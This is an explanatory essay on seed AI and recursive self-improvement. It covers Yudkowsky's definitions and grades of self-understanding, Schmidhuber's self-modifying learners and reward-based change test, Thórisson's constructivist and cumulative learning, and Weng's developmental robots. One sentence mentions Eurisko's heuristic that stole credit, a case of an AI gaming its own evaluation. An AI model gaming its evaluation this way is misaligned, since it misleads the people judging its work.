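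Natural selection cannot plan ahead. DNA has 64 three-letter codes but uses them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution has never reassigned a spare code to a new amino acid, because in a complex organism the change would ruin almost everything else unless millions of other changes came with it. Evolution is weak self-improvement with a slight element of strong self-improvement, and it has neither the design nor the understanding of a seed AI.

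Yudkowsky also classed human culture as weak self-improvement, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but has not yet changed the brain. LessWrong's *Recursive self-improvement* similarly describes cultural progress as self-improvement that is not recursive. Hall looks at the scientific community instead of the individual. A person has slow access to long-term memory, grows old and dies, but the community does not share these limits. Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. If the improver is the community, it includes scientific methods, instruments and computers, all of which have improved.

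Yudkowsky tested a similar claim with the chip maker Intel, whose engineers use existing computers to design new ones. At the time, chips were doubling in power about every eighteen months. He guessed that giving the engineers computers from ten years in the past or future would change the doubling time by about a month. But if the engineers were software running on the chips, moving them to chips six doublings ahead would speed up progress 64-fold. He admitted he did not know how Intel worked. A commenter on *Sustained Strong Recursion* objected that nobody could simulate the latest chips on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky answered that a cluster of old machines would do.

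Culture is therefore weak self-improvement if the improver is the brain, but at least partly strong if the improver includes methods and tools. Hanson similarly said that whether a self-rewriting AI looks new or familiar depends on which abstractions one uses. Yudkowsky's choice of the brain is reasonable for his purpose, since a seed AI would add precisely the ability to redesign the brain or its equivalent. Culture lacks that ability, so it is not a biological version of a seed AI.

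A student discovers that self-testing works better than rereading, and then uses self-testing to learn about other study methods. The student has improved their own ability to improve and understands the change, which makes this the closest natural case to a seed AI. This is strong self-improvement, but on a small scale, because it changes only habits. People cannot observe or adjust how their brains form memories or reinforce skills, both of which Yudkowsky listed among the processes a machine might be able to inspect in itself.

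A chess program that learns by self-play uses the results of its games to adjust the numbers by which it judges positions. As it gets better, its games become more instructive, so part of what improves it also improves. But the programmers wrote the rule that turns results into adjustments, and nothing the program learns about chess helps it revise that rule. Yudkowsky used the term "tool-level AI" for systems that learn in one domain by a method fixed in advance. However well the program plays, its self-improvement is mostly weak, and it is not a seed AI.

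A program can rewrite its own code without understanding it. Some computer viruses alter their code to avoid detection but keep doing the same thing, which Yampolskiy classes as mere self-modification. Genetic programming goes further by making random changes to a population of programs and keeping the ones that score best on a task. This is only weak self-improvement, because the procedure that breeds the programs does not improve. A program that also bred better breeding procedures could be strongly self-improving, but it still would not be a seed AI under either of Yudkowsky's main definitions, because both require understanding.

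### Does it have to rewrite its code?

Rewriting code is a poor test on its own, because the virus changes its code without gaining any ability and the chess program gains ability without changing its code. It was a natural test in 1999, when programmers wrote much of an AI program's knowledge by hand. But computers store programs and data in the same form, and a fixed program can treat data as instructions, as Eurisko did with its heuristics. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on a large set of learned numbers, so the behaviour can change completely while the code stays the same.

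Yampolskiy also concentrates on code because a recursive self-improver might replace most of its code from one generation to the next, which makes it unclear what "self" it is improving. To avoid this problem, he suggests calling the process "Recursive Source-code Improvement", in which a system creates a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. But this name would leave out a system that became better at learning only through changes to its learned numbers.

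A better test is whether a system's changes to itself reach its acquisition machinery, the parts that produce its knowledge and skills, such as its learning procedures. If a fixed procedure does all the learning, new data can change what the system knows but not how it learns. If the learned data also determines what the system studies next, how it practises or how far it adjusts after a mistake, then learning also changes how the system learns. Access to the code still matters, because learned data may be unable to affect some parts of the acquisition machinery.

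The system must also be able to work with whatever it is changing. Yudkowsky worried that knowledge written by programmers might be "opaque", meaning the AI could use it but not modify it. He thought the best solution was for the AI to create its own content, because it could also improve what it could create. Neural networks don't fit this rule neatly, because training produces their weights, but the resulting system generally cannot identify what each weight does.

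### How much must it understand?

In principle, a program could improve itself without insight. Yampolskiy describes a brute-force method that goes through every program up to a certain length and selects one it can prove is better. This would find the best program if one existed, but it would take an impractical amount of computing. The alternative is a system with enough scientific competence to design and test its own replacement. He considers it an open question whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

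Yudkowsky distinguished four grades of understanding. At the lowest, a program can change code without changing the method it carries out, as a compiler does. At the second, it recognises that two different pieces of code serve the same purpose. At the third, it can connect a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, to the algorithm responsible. At the fourth, it understands how the whole system produces intelligence and can trace this down to the code and stored data.

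The third grade is probably the minimum for a working seed AI, since it is the first at which the program could invent a new algorithm to improve its own thinking. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI able to invent algorithms will not necessarily invent good ones. The AI also does not have to understand all of itself at once. He expected a young AI to work on small parts of itself, with the programmers supplying clear measures of success, because it would find itself as hard to understand as any other complex system.

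Self-understanding also has to affect what the AI does. Yudkowsky imagined an AI called Aisa that notices that giving a certain process more computing power produces useful thoughts in certain situations, and then starts doing so deliberately. He recalled Lenat's remark that Cyc knew there was a thing called Cyc, and that Cyc was a computer, but did not know that it was Cyc. For Yudkowsky, knowing this makes a difference in planning, because Aisa can decide which heuristic it will use but can only predict which one a similar AI will use. None of this requires consciousness. In 1999 Yudkowsky had already written that a seed AI needed self-awareness only in the sense of having a model of itself.

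Current usage is looser. Der Spiegel (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as improvement in a loop, and quotes Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as writing that such systems had not yet been achieved but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". An AI that ran experiments and trained a better successor would fit this description even if it knew no more than human researchers about how either system worked internally. It would be a seed AI only to the extent that it understood what it was changing.

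### Intelligence has to come first

A seed AI can start out weak, but it needs some intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky warned against writing something simple and expecting it to make itself intelligent. He called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". Until the parts of the system work together, it has no general intelligence to apply to itself, and even then it has very little, so the programmers have to do the work in the meantime. He expected that a supposed AI without significant intelligence to start with would remain no better than an optimising compiler.

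He conceded that this was not a proof. Evolution had produced general intelligence without being intelligent itself, so an unintelligent core might work in theory. This disturbed him because he could not think of a way to give such a system anything like human morality.

It was also unclear how intelligent the core had to be. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with a built-in sense for code might beat people at programming while its general intelligence was still below theirs. Hall suspected that the core had to be a little more intelligent than the average person. He estimated that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done while one with 140 or 200 improved itself exponentially. Yampolskiy mentions critics who think that the process needs more than human ability to start, which he calls a kind of "Catch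 22". If they are right, a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense is impossible, because people would have to build a superhuman machine before it could start to help them. Eurisko and the compiler are evidence that a core can be too weak, but they show little about how much more intelligent it would have to be.

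## What an open-domain self-improver has to do

The designers of a chess program know it will play chess, so they can choose a learning method that suits the game. A seed AI would have to work in an open domain, a range of tasks and environments that its designers did not fix in advance. It would need to model unfamiliar environments and acquire subskills in them, which are limited abilities, such as reading a map, used in larger tasks. It would also need to improve its own methods of acquiring subskills.

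Each of these capacities depends on the others. A robot sent to deliver parcels in a strange town needs some model of the town to know which subskills to learn, but it can't build much of a model until it can read street signs. To learn faster, it has to study its own learning. That means modelling itself as well as the town, and acquiring skills such as programming and running experiments. Any improvement in how it learns then helps it model the next town and learn new skills faster.

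### How well a model fits

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, has argued that a learner in a complex world must work by modelling it. The practical reason is that a machine in an open domain has to find out for itself what affects what, and store the answer in a form it can use for more than one purpose. A thermostat doesn't have to do this, because its designer already knew that heaters warm rooms. *Cumulative Learning With Causal-Relational Models* (Thórisson and Talbot, 2018) instead bases the claim on the good regulator theorem, a result in control theory by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. This is weaker support, because the theorem counts a controller as a model of a system if the controller's actions are a fixed function of the system's state, which is true even of a thermostat.

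A programmer can label any piece of data "hamburger" without the program having a model of a hamburger. In his 2002 essay, Yudkowsky therefore distinguished four degrees of fit between a model and reality, each harder to meet than the last. The table applies them to the delivery robot, an invented example, and then to the robot's own rules of thumb.

| Degree of fit | What the model makes possible | In the town | In the robot itself |
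|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Parts of the model correspond to parts of reality | Its map matches the streets | It registers each use of its rule "take the main road" |
| Predictive | Correct predictions | It expects the main road to be slow at five o'clock | It expects the rule to fail on market days |
| Decisive | Choosing the best of several known actions by predicting their effects | It picks the fastest of three routes it knows | It picks between this rule and another it already has |
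| Manipulative | Starting from a desired result and inventing actions that lead to it | It works out a new route through a car park | It writes a new rule for market days |

A sensory fit is weak evidence by itself, because the correspondence may exist only in the programmer's mind. Correct predictions are harder to fake. They could concern events in the outside world, a simulated world or the AI's own thought processes, but Yudkowsky considered the outside world the strongest test.

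The step from decision to manipulation depends on how many actions are possible. A machine with twenty possible moves can predict the result of each and choose the best. But there are about ten trillion sequences of ten such moves, too many to check one by one. To choose a sequence, the machine has to reason backwards from the goal to something that would bring it about, and from there to an action it can take now.

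Thórisson and Talbot proposed models that a learner can use both to predict and to plan. Each model links a condition, A, to an outcome, B. When the learner observes A, it expects B, and when it wants B, it considers bringing about A. A correlation between A and B is enough for prediction, but planning requires that A cause B. In Yudkowsky's example, a listener can predict sunrise from a rooster's crowing, although the crowing doesn't make the sun rise. A machine that only observed could keep mistaking the correlation for a cause indefinitely, but one that tried to make the sun rise sooner by waking the rooster would soon discover its mistake.

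Even a good learner will have some wrong models. Thórisson and Talbot point out that an agent can observe only a small fraction of the variables around it, so a fully deterministic world will often look random to it. Their learner therefore keeps revising its models. When a model predicts correctly, the learner makes a copy with looser conditions, in case the model holds more widely. When a prediction fails, it makes a narrower copy that fits what happened. It tests these copies against events without acting on them, and adopts those that improve on the originals.

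An open domain still has limits. *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning* (Thórisson, 2020) hypothesizes that a learner of this kind could handle any phenomenon under two conditions. Its initial program must refer to something it can observe from the start, and each new phenomenon must share at least one observable or inferred feature with what it already knows. "Open" therefore means that nobody listed the tasks beforehand, but a task unconnected to anything the machine can detect or infer would remain out of reach.

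Applying the same degrees of fit to the machine itself adds a complication. Suppose a plan has three necessary steps. The first is worth taking only if the machine will later take the other two, so it has to predict its own decisions to reason about the plan. Yudkowsky noted that many older planning programs had a built-in assumption that they would take the later steps. That works until the program starts changing itself, because the later steps may then depend on a version that decides differently.

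### A sense for program code

A seed AI has to understand programs to reach the manipulative degree with its own workings. The "codic cortex" in Yudkowsky's 2000 plan, a sense for code, would help with this. In the 2002 essay he compared a human programmer, who has no such sense, to a blind painter who draws a picture one pixel at a time.

His test case was the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program finds the fortieth number by calling itself to find the thirty-eighth and thirty-ninth, each of which requires further calls. Another works up from the start of the sequence, keeping only the last two numbers. The two listings look different, but a machine with a sense for code would see them as the same thing, much as a person recognizes a chess pawn as the same object when it is tilted.

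The difference in speed also matters. The simplest version of the first program makes more than 300 million calls to compute the fortieth Fibonacci number, while the second takes about forty steps. A self-improver has to recognize that the two programs serve the same purpose, which makes it safe to swap one for the other, and that the first is far slower, which makes the swap worthwhile.

Yudkowsky took his design principle from the psychologist Roger Shepard's research on colour vision. Natural surfaces differ in roughly five to seven independent ways in how they reflect light, so the human eye's three kinds of colour receptor are too few to tell all surfaces apart. But natural daylight varies in only three ways, so three kinds are exactly enough to correct for the lighting and see a surface as the same colour at noon and at sunset. Yudkowsky concluded that a sense exists mainly to recognise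 what stays the same. The designer of a sense for code should therefore first decide which programs ought to look alike, and then choose the features to detect.

He also warned that a sense that worked equally well on every possible program would probably be extracting the wrong information. Human vision is useless on random dots because it relies on the regularities of ordinary scenes. Computability theory supports this, since no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same thing. A sense for code could work only on the kinds of program that people or the machine tend to write.

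Yudkowsky expected this sense to be hard to build and suggested practising on easier ones, first for simulated billiard balls and then for a Go board of 100 by 100 points. The AI would receive the true state of every ball or stone directly, so it would not have to reconstruct objects from patterns of light. He thought skipping that work was worthwhile but called it dangerous, because it took the AI further from the only working example of general intelligence.

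Language models have since learned to program from text, without a hand-designed sense for code, so the proposal was at least not the only way to get a machine that programs well. It also left a gap for neural networks, because a sense for code would let such a machine examine the program that runs its network, but not the learned numbers that hold most of the network's abilities.

### Acquiring skills and keeping them

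Yudkowsky would not supply an AI's skills directly, because he thought competence in a field comes from general talents and experience, and the talents come from built-in subsystems. One subsystem contributes to several talents, and each competence draws on several talents. He cited evidence that the part of the human brain that recognises faces also helps people acquire other kinds of very fine visual expertise. A designer who left out an equivalent subsystem because an AI has no need to recognise faces might lose a general ability.

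Listing skills by hand also quickly becomes impossible. Yudkowsky imagined engineers who don't know how addition works and try to store every sum as a separate fact. For pairs of 32-bit numbers, the size many chips of the time handled, they would need about 18 billion billion entries, all of which a short procedure could replace. He conceded that the comparison was a little unfair to real AI projects, whose problems might have other causes. But it shows the advantage of building a system that can work out answers, particularly when nobody knows which ones it will need.

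A skill that programmers supply ready-made has another drawback, which Yudkowsky called isolation. Someone who learns to read maps also learns about scale, landmarks and getting lost, but a machine given map-reading as a finished module has none of this knowledge to draw on when a map is wrong.

A machine that learns one skill after another also has to keep the earlier ones. *Cumulative Learning* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2019) defines the kind of learning this requires. A cumulative learner uses a single body of knowledge to "continually and recursively integrate new information" from many contexts into that same body. If the delivery robot discovers that wet cobbles are slippery, it should connect this with what it knows about braking, ice and other towns. It should do so even if the new information contradicts the old, and without waiting for a task that needs it.

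This rules out the common approach of finishing a system's training before using it. Thórisson and colleagues want a system that never stops learning. They describe a scale based on how much old data the learner needs to consult. At one end, it retrains on everything it has ever seen. At the other, it updates its current model using only the latest observation, which takes less computation but makes mistakes harder to undo.

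The best-known failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys the ability to do old ones. In a neural network, the same connections serve many tasks, and training on a new task changes their strengths to suit it, even when old tasks relied on the previous values. One remedy is to freeze the connections that matter for old tasks, but this leaves fewer and fewer connections for learning new ones. Another is to practise the old tasks alongside each new one, but rehearsing every earlier task once per addition takes 4,950 rehearsals for a hundred tasks. Any remedy has to balance stability, the retention of old knowledge, against plasticity, the ability to learn more.

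A learner with limited memory has to forget some of what it learns. Thórisson and colleagues want it to replace wrong knowledge with correct knowledge, compress many particular facts into general ones, and discard what has proved least useful. They distinguish between lowering an item's priority, which saves time because the learner considers it less often, and deleting it, which saves space.

They also distinguish "forward transfer", the effect of present learning on future tasks, from "backward transfer", its effect on tasks already learned. An ideal learner would gain in both directions, so if it already played tennis, learning squash would improve its tennis. They reported that backward transfer was extremely negative in much of the machine learning of 2019.

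Many experiments also make the learner's job easier by telling it when a new task begins. Thórisson and colleagues ask whether playing tennis against Rafael Nadal is a different task from playing against Roger Federer, playing doubles, or playing against a child. Outside the laboratory, nobody tells the learner where one task ends and another begins, so it has to decide for itself how much of its old skill applies. Success on labelled tasks alone does not show that a machine can do this.

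*Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* (Schmidhuber, 2002) describes a program that protects old skills by making them impossible to change. The program receives a sequence of problems and searches for code that solves each one. It stores successful code in permanent memory, where later candidate solutions can reuse it. To avoid wasting time, it gives each candidate a share of the running time no larger than the candidate's probability. In a search of a million steps, a candidate with a probability of one in a thousand would get at most a thousand steps.

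The program learned a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for any number of disks. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. This is forward transfer without forgetting, on small, well-defined problems. But because storage is permanent, the program could not use new knowledge to improve a stored solution, only build a better one from it.

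### What improves the improver?

Thórisson and colleagues include learning to learn among the abilities of a cumulative learner. It helps to have some notation for this. Let *L* be the learning procedure and *e* the learner's experience of a task. The resulting skill is then

*s* = *L*(*e*).

More experience gives a better skill, but *L* stays the same. Now add a procedure *M* that changes *L* in the light of a record, *h*, of how well it has been working:

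*L*′ = *M*(*L*, *h*).

If *L* practises every part of a task equally, *M* might detect that most of the errors come from a few parts and change *L* to concentrate on those. Because this changes what the previous section called the acquisition machinery, every skill the machine learns afterwards could benefit.

But *M* is a procedure too, and a poor one will make poor changes. A second improver could work on *M*, a third on the second, and so on without end. Wherever the designers stop, the top level stays as they made it. Good had described this series of improvers in his 1959 lecture.

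The self-referential answer is to let *M* edit itself:

*M*′ = *M*(*M*, *h*).

The machine stores *M* in the same form as *L*, so *M* can do to its own instructions whatever it can do to *L*. The machine therefore doesn't need a separate procedure at each level. Eurisko had partly achieved this by letting heuristics work on other heuristics.

Schmidhuber began pursuing the idea in his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (Schmidhuber, 1987), which drew on Eurisko and its successor Cyrano. He proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. He wrote that "we do not want to stop at the first meta-level", and suggested applying some initial strategies to themselves so that better ones could evolve. Schmidhuber admitted that his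 experiments did not produce a concrete case of self-reference and that his computers were too weak to make one likely.

*Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of the field that grew out of such work, dates the first appearance of learning to learn in the literature to this thesis. Good's lecture shows that the general idea is at least 28 years older. Schmidhuber added an attempt to turn the idea into working methods.

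Schmidhuber's later paper *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm* (1993) describes a neural network that can change its own connections. Every connection has an address. Some of the network's outputs select a connection to read, and the network receives that connection's strength as an input. Other outputs select a connection to change and set the size of the change. With binary addresses, ten outputs are enough to select any one of a thousand connections. The network also receives its own errors as inputs, so it can in principle learn a rule for turning errors into changes. It can also change the connections that control this process, so a single network contains every level of improver, each improving the one below.

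The network still needed an ordinary learning algorithm to get started. Schmidhuber supplied one that adjusts the initial connections in small steps to reduce the total error, in order to find a network that would change itself usefully. The network could not change this algorithm or the measure of error. He presented the design as a thought experiment and reported no tests. The computation required for each step grew slightly faster than the square of the number of connections, and he expected the search to get stuck often in settings that no small change would improve.

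The following year, *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) described a system that did run. It chooses its instructions at random, according to probabilities stored for each place in its program. Two special instructions raise or lower these probabilities, including their own. A sequence of instructions that makes such changes is called a self-modification program, and it can affect how likely later self-modification programs are to be good. At the start, nearly everything the system does is random.

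It needs a way to tell which changes to keep. If *R*(*t*) is the total reward up to time *t*, a first change that began at time *u* survives only as long as

[*R*(*t*) − *R*(*u*)] / (*t* − *u*) > *R*(*t*) / *t*.

The average reward since a change began must be higher than the average over the machine's whole life. Each later change must also do better than every earlier one still in force. When a change fails, the system restores the old probabilities it had saved. All the time spent on learning counts, including time spent judging changes, so a change that produces good skills too slowly will fail the test. Schmidhuber demonstrated the system only on toy problems, such as a simple maze.

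The procedure that applies this test is the only part the system can't modify. The regress therefore ends in a fixed way of judging results rather than a fixed method of learning. This gives the system more freedom, because the procedure only has to check whether rewards are arriving faster, not specify how to learn. The procedure does need protection, as Eurisko's credit-stealing heuristic had shown.

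Schmidhuber later proposed going further with his Gödel machine of 2003, which, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), leaves every component open to change, even the part that proves theorems about possible changes. The survey also traces the 1993 network forward to recent ones by Kazuki Irie and colleagues, including networks from 2025 that learn their own algorithms for continual learning. One aim of changing *L* in those networks is to get an *L* that does not forget.

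### When better learning pays for itself

Changing *L* takes time that the machine could have used to learn skills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine needs 100 trials to learn each new skill. Finding and testing a certain change to *L* takes 60 trials, and afterwards each skill needs only 80.

| Skills still to learn | Trials without the change | Trials with the change | Trials saved |
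|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 140 | −40 |
| 2 | 200 | 220 | −20 |
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 860 | 140 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 4,060 | 940 |

After three skills, the change has saved as many trials as it took to make. In general, a change that takes *c* trials to make and saves *d* trials on each of *n* later skills is worth making when *nd* > *c*. This change is therefore worth making if the machine has fifty skills left to learn, but not if it has only two.

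If the designers know which skills the machine will need, they can count them and decide before release whether the change is worth 60 trials. They can also train those skills in advance and leave the machine with nothing to learn. They can do neither for skills that nobody has foreseen, so they have to prepare the machine by improving *L* or by giving it general knowledge that many skills might use. The more of a machine's future tasks are unforeseen, the more of its preparation has to go into improving its ability to learn.

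The machine doesn't need the exact number of future skills to evaluate the change. If it is equally likely to face two more skills or twenty, the change loses 20 trials in the first case and saves 340 in the second. The change saves 160 trials on average, so it is worth making despite the even chance of a loss.

All this assumes that the new skills are similar enough to the old ones for the change to help. If it helps with only half of them, the average saving falls to 10 trials and the break-even point moves from three skills to six. If it also adds 10 trials to each skill in the other half, the average saving falls to 5 and the break-even point moves to twelve. Schmidhuber's 1994 report opens with the extreme version of this problem. Almost all logically possible tasks are so irregular that past examples give no clue to new ones, and no *L* can generalise on them. Learning works because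 the real world is far more regular than that. An improver of learning depends on the regularities it has found continuing to hold, which is less certain in a domain nobody chose.

Improving *M* takes longer to become worthwhile. Suppose that a change to *M* takes 90 trials and reduces the number needed for each later change to *L* from 60 to 30. It takes three more changes to *L* to save those 90 trials, and each of those changes must itself be justified by the skills it helps the system learn. Letting *M* edit itself removes the need for an endless series of higher-level procedures, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to improve the higher levels.

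The same numbers show a problem with Schmidhuber's test. If the learner earns one unit of reward for every skill and starts the change to *L* after five skills, at trial 500, then two skills later it has earned 2 units in the 220 trials since the change began. That is 0.0091 per trial, against 0.0097 over its whole life, so the test would cancel the change. After three skills the two averages are equal, and after four the average since the change is higher, at 0.0105 against 0.0102. The test finds the right break-even point, but it cancels a good change if it runs too soon.

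Schmidhuber's design partly allows for this. The judge doesn't run while a self-modification program is in progress, and the program determines when it ends. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a later version in which the timing of the tests can also depend on the learner's policy. A slow improvement can therefore remain in place until its benefits show, though a bad change can also remain longer.

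An earlier change also saves more trials. If the learner will acquire twenty skills, making the change before the first saves 340 trials, making it after the tenth saves 140, and making it after the seventeenth saves none. The best time to improve *L* is therefore at the beginning, but that is also when the machine has the least experience to help it tell a good change from a bad one.

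## The argument that such a system develops and does not ship finished

The makers of a tax program decide what it can do before they release it. It takes in new figures every year, but it works in the same way until they send out another version. Software of this kind is a static product. The alternative is a developmental process, a course of growth in which later structure depends on earlier structure, experience and teaching. The argument that a seed AI for an open domain has to develop runs as follows:

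1. Its designers do not know its tasks when they design it.
2. It therefore has to acquire skills for those tasks while it is in operation.
3. Its acquisition machinery changes as well as its skills.
4. What it becomes depends on the order of its experience and teaching.
5. At first it is too weak to improve itself unaided.
6. The best specification of its architecture is therefore a seed, a set of rules of change and a history.

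Three works supply most of these steps, though they differ on some. *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, 2001) proposed robots that people would raise rather than program for each task. Yudkowsky's 2002 essay described a mind "built in its own presence", which helps its programmers as soon as it has any intelligence to contribute. *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (Thórisson, 2009) argued that hand-built systems should give way to systems that construct themselves. Weng and Thórisson both started from unknown tasks. Thórisson and Yudkowsky expected the acquisition machinery to change, while Weng kept his fixed. Weng paid the most attention to the order of teaching, and Yudkowsky to the machine's early weakness.

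### Tasks nobody has listed

Weng and colleagues observed that engineers usually begin with a task that they understand and the machine does not. They choose a way of representing the task and write a program around it. Sensor data may then adjust some numbers in the representation, which is what the group meant by machine learning, but the machine cannot do anything the representation leaves out. A program that reads car number plates might learn a new typeface this way, but it would never learn to recognise the driver.

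The engineers of a developmental robot do not know what its future owners will want to teach it. They design a body suited to its surroundings and a developmental program, which has to form its own representations of whatever tasks turn up. They switch the robot on, an event the group called its "birth", and people teach it while it works. In Michigan State University's *The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Weng concluded that the programmer should not discard any information from the sensors in advance, because some future task may need it. The designer of a developmental robot therefore has to keep information about colour, which the designer of the number-plate reader can safely ignore.

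Weng's robot SAIL was an early prototype. After a person had pushed it along the corridors of a large building, it could use two video cameras to find its own way through similar corridors. People showed it toys and guided its hand to them, and it learned to recognise the toys and reach for them. They could also press a "good" or "bad" button to encourage or discourage what it did. SAIL was still far from the group's aim of a robot that could learn any job people could teach it. On the day the article appeared, Molloy (2001), in *ROBOT*, posted its summary to the mailing list where Yudkowsky had introduced seed AI. Molloy told readers not to worry, because the scientists meant "brain" and not "mind".

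Thórisson reached the same starting point after nearly two decades of building large AI systems by hand. In Muehlhauser's interview *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, he recalled asking what a system would need in order to manage "after it leaves the lab". It would have to take over work that designers normally do, such as picking worthwhile tasks, deciding which inputs and outputs each task needs, and arranging the training. It would also have to reuse old skills, set its own subgoals, and eventually judge and improve how it does all of this. He was content to call the work seed AI, developmental AI or constructivist AI. The last name comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children construct their own knowledge, but Thórisson described it as little more than a nod to him.

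Designers could instead train a machine in a very broad range of skills and then freeze it. If the training covers enough, most unforeseen tasks will resemble something in it. Foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data, have made this a serious option. A frozen model can handle many tasks that its makers never listed, and can even pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions while its learned numbers stay the same. So although designers who don't know the tasks in advance cannot prepare each skill separately, it doesn't follow that the machine must go on learning after release.

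To reach that conclusion, the argument must also assume that some tasks will depend on things nobody could have put into the training. This is reasonable for an open domain. A delivery robot cannot learn in advance the layout of a building site that changes every week. But it could store each new layout without changing its skills, so the example supports acquiring new knowledge in operation better than it supports acquiring new skills. Plenty of ordinary software keeps working after minor unexpected changes, so Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) went too far when they wrote, in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, that a hand-crafted system is likely to fail if its environment changes unpredictably, "no matter how minor" the change.

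*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts the "manual AI approach", in which researchers look for the pieces of intelligence one by one and hope that somebody will eventually combine them, with algorithms that generate AI. Such an algorithm could still produce a finished machine that never changed again.

### Changing the machinery that learns

Thórisson based his case against building by hand on his own systems, which had grown to more than 80 modules. The modules were mostly written by hand and depended on one another's data formats. One system gave Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO the skills to play board games with children. Another, an automated radio host, learned to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses while talking to people, but it could not reorganise its own modules.

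Thórisson had also spent a decade on a method for building such systems. He concluded that it improved on standard methods at best linearly, while troublesome interactions between modules grew exponentially with system size. A function such as attention was particularly hard to add because it has to reach into every part of the system. He expected progress by these methods to stop before long, no matter how long researchers kept working on them.

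In constructivist AI, his alternative, the designer specifies how the system should grow rather than its finished parts. The system compares its own condition over days, months and years to check that it is growing as specified. It uses feedback from the world and from its own internal processes to decide which changes to keep. It also has to track how long its own thinking takes so that it can plan its learning around real deadlines.

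The system's components should be small and simple, because the system needs more intelligence to understand larger ones. Thórisson could not say how small they had to be. He still saw a role for programming by hand.

His evidence was narrow, and he admitted that readers might object to his generalising from two systems. The later success of large neural networks supports part of his complaint, since training produces their internal organisation without anyone fitting the modules together. But people wrote the training procedures, and the networks escaped many of the limits of hand assembly without redesigning how they learned. His diagnosis has therefore held up better than the claim that a system must manage its own growth. In *The Future of AI Research*, Thórisson and Minsky (2022) still called for a new kind of system that creates and manages its knowledge incrementally and autonomously.

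How deep the changes go is a separate matter. Thórisson and colleagues used "self-programming" for a system that writes its own programs, with the details depending on its experience, and distinguished three levels of it:

- At level one, the system combines the basic actions it already has. A delivery robot that can turn, roll and grip might write itself a routine for opening gates.
- At level two, it also creates new basic actions. The robot might make "open a gate" a single step that it can use in any plan.
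- At level three, it also changes the principles by which it does these things. The robot might alter the way it invents and tests routines.

Changing the acquisition machinery, in the full sense that a seed AI requires, means reaching level three.

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, designed his program NARS to stay below that level. It reasons with uncertain knowledge and limited time. According to Temple University's *NARS as an AGI*, the program learns all its knowledge of the world, and the meaning of a concept can change as it learns. The rules of grammar and inference, and the mechanisms that control them, are built in. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) describes a single process of reasoning and learning that carries out all the system's cognitive functions and can revise any belief. If such a fixed process is general enough, the system does not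 need to rewrite it.

Weng's robots also had a fixed core, the developmental program, which he compared to the genome that stays the same in every cell while a newborn becomes an adult. A system can therefore develop a great deal without changing the program that governs its development.

Thórisson and colleagues, including Wang, conceded that a self-programming system has more ways to go wrong and, without good principles to guide its changes, may well do worse than an ordinary program. They still thought that to adapt to a wide range of tasks, a system needed to modify itself more deeply than traditional software can. Nobody has shown that the range of human tasks requires level three. But a machine that learns through a procedure it can never improve is at most weakly self-improving, so Wang's objection removes the part of the argument specific to seed AI and does not affect the general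 case for development.

Another difficulty, which Turing raised and Thórisson and colleagues accepted, is that some unchanging program underlies every change. On this view, a seed AI is a static product after all, and everything it learns is merely data for that program.

The machine's base program is fixed, but we can infer very little from this about what the machine will do. The instructions built into a computer chip are fixed too, and the same chip can run a chess program or a payroll. If the base program contains the learning method, that method will limit everything built on it, but if it contains only the means of running and storing programs, it hardly limits the learning method at all. A designer who calls a system developmental should therefore be able to say which parts can never change.

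### Why the order might matter

Weng and colleagues pointed out that a robot has to learn to hold a pen before it can learn to write, so some orders of teaching fail. Wang states in his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* that an intelligent system's behaviour at any time depends on its innate design and its acquired experience. Neither point shows that two orders that both work will produce different machines, because two systems might have the same experiences in a different order and end up alike.

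The order of lessons makes no difference to some learners. A program that counts how often each word occurs in ten books will reach the same totals whichever of the 3,628,800 possible orders it reads them in.

The order of a machine's experiences usually makes some difference if some of them change how it learns from later ones. Suppose a robot gains 10 points of skill from an ordinary lesson, and a lesson on how to study doubles the gain from every lesson after it. The robot ends with 20 points if it has the study lesson first, but only 10 if it has the ordinary lesson first.

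The difference may not last. Over 100 lessons, the robot ends with 1,980 points if the special lesson comes first and 1,940 if it comes fifth, a gap of about 2%. In this example, the order of the lessons affects how quickly the robot learns much more than how it turns out.

A lasting difference is more likely when the robot's early experience affects what it experiences later. Weng listed this among the conditions a developmental robot must handle, because what it senses next depends on what it does now. If someone presses the "bad" button whenever a young robot enters the kitchen, it may stop going there and never discover that the kitchen has become safe. Retraining the robot on a shuffled record of everything it has seen would not help, since the record contains nothing about the kitchen after it became safe.

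Thórisson hoped that a system would grow "in a reasonably predictable way from a small seed", guided by the top-level goals its designers gave it. The more fully he succeeded, the less the details of the system's history would matter. A designer would probably want that history to determine which skills the system acquires but not whether it remains safe to use.

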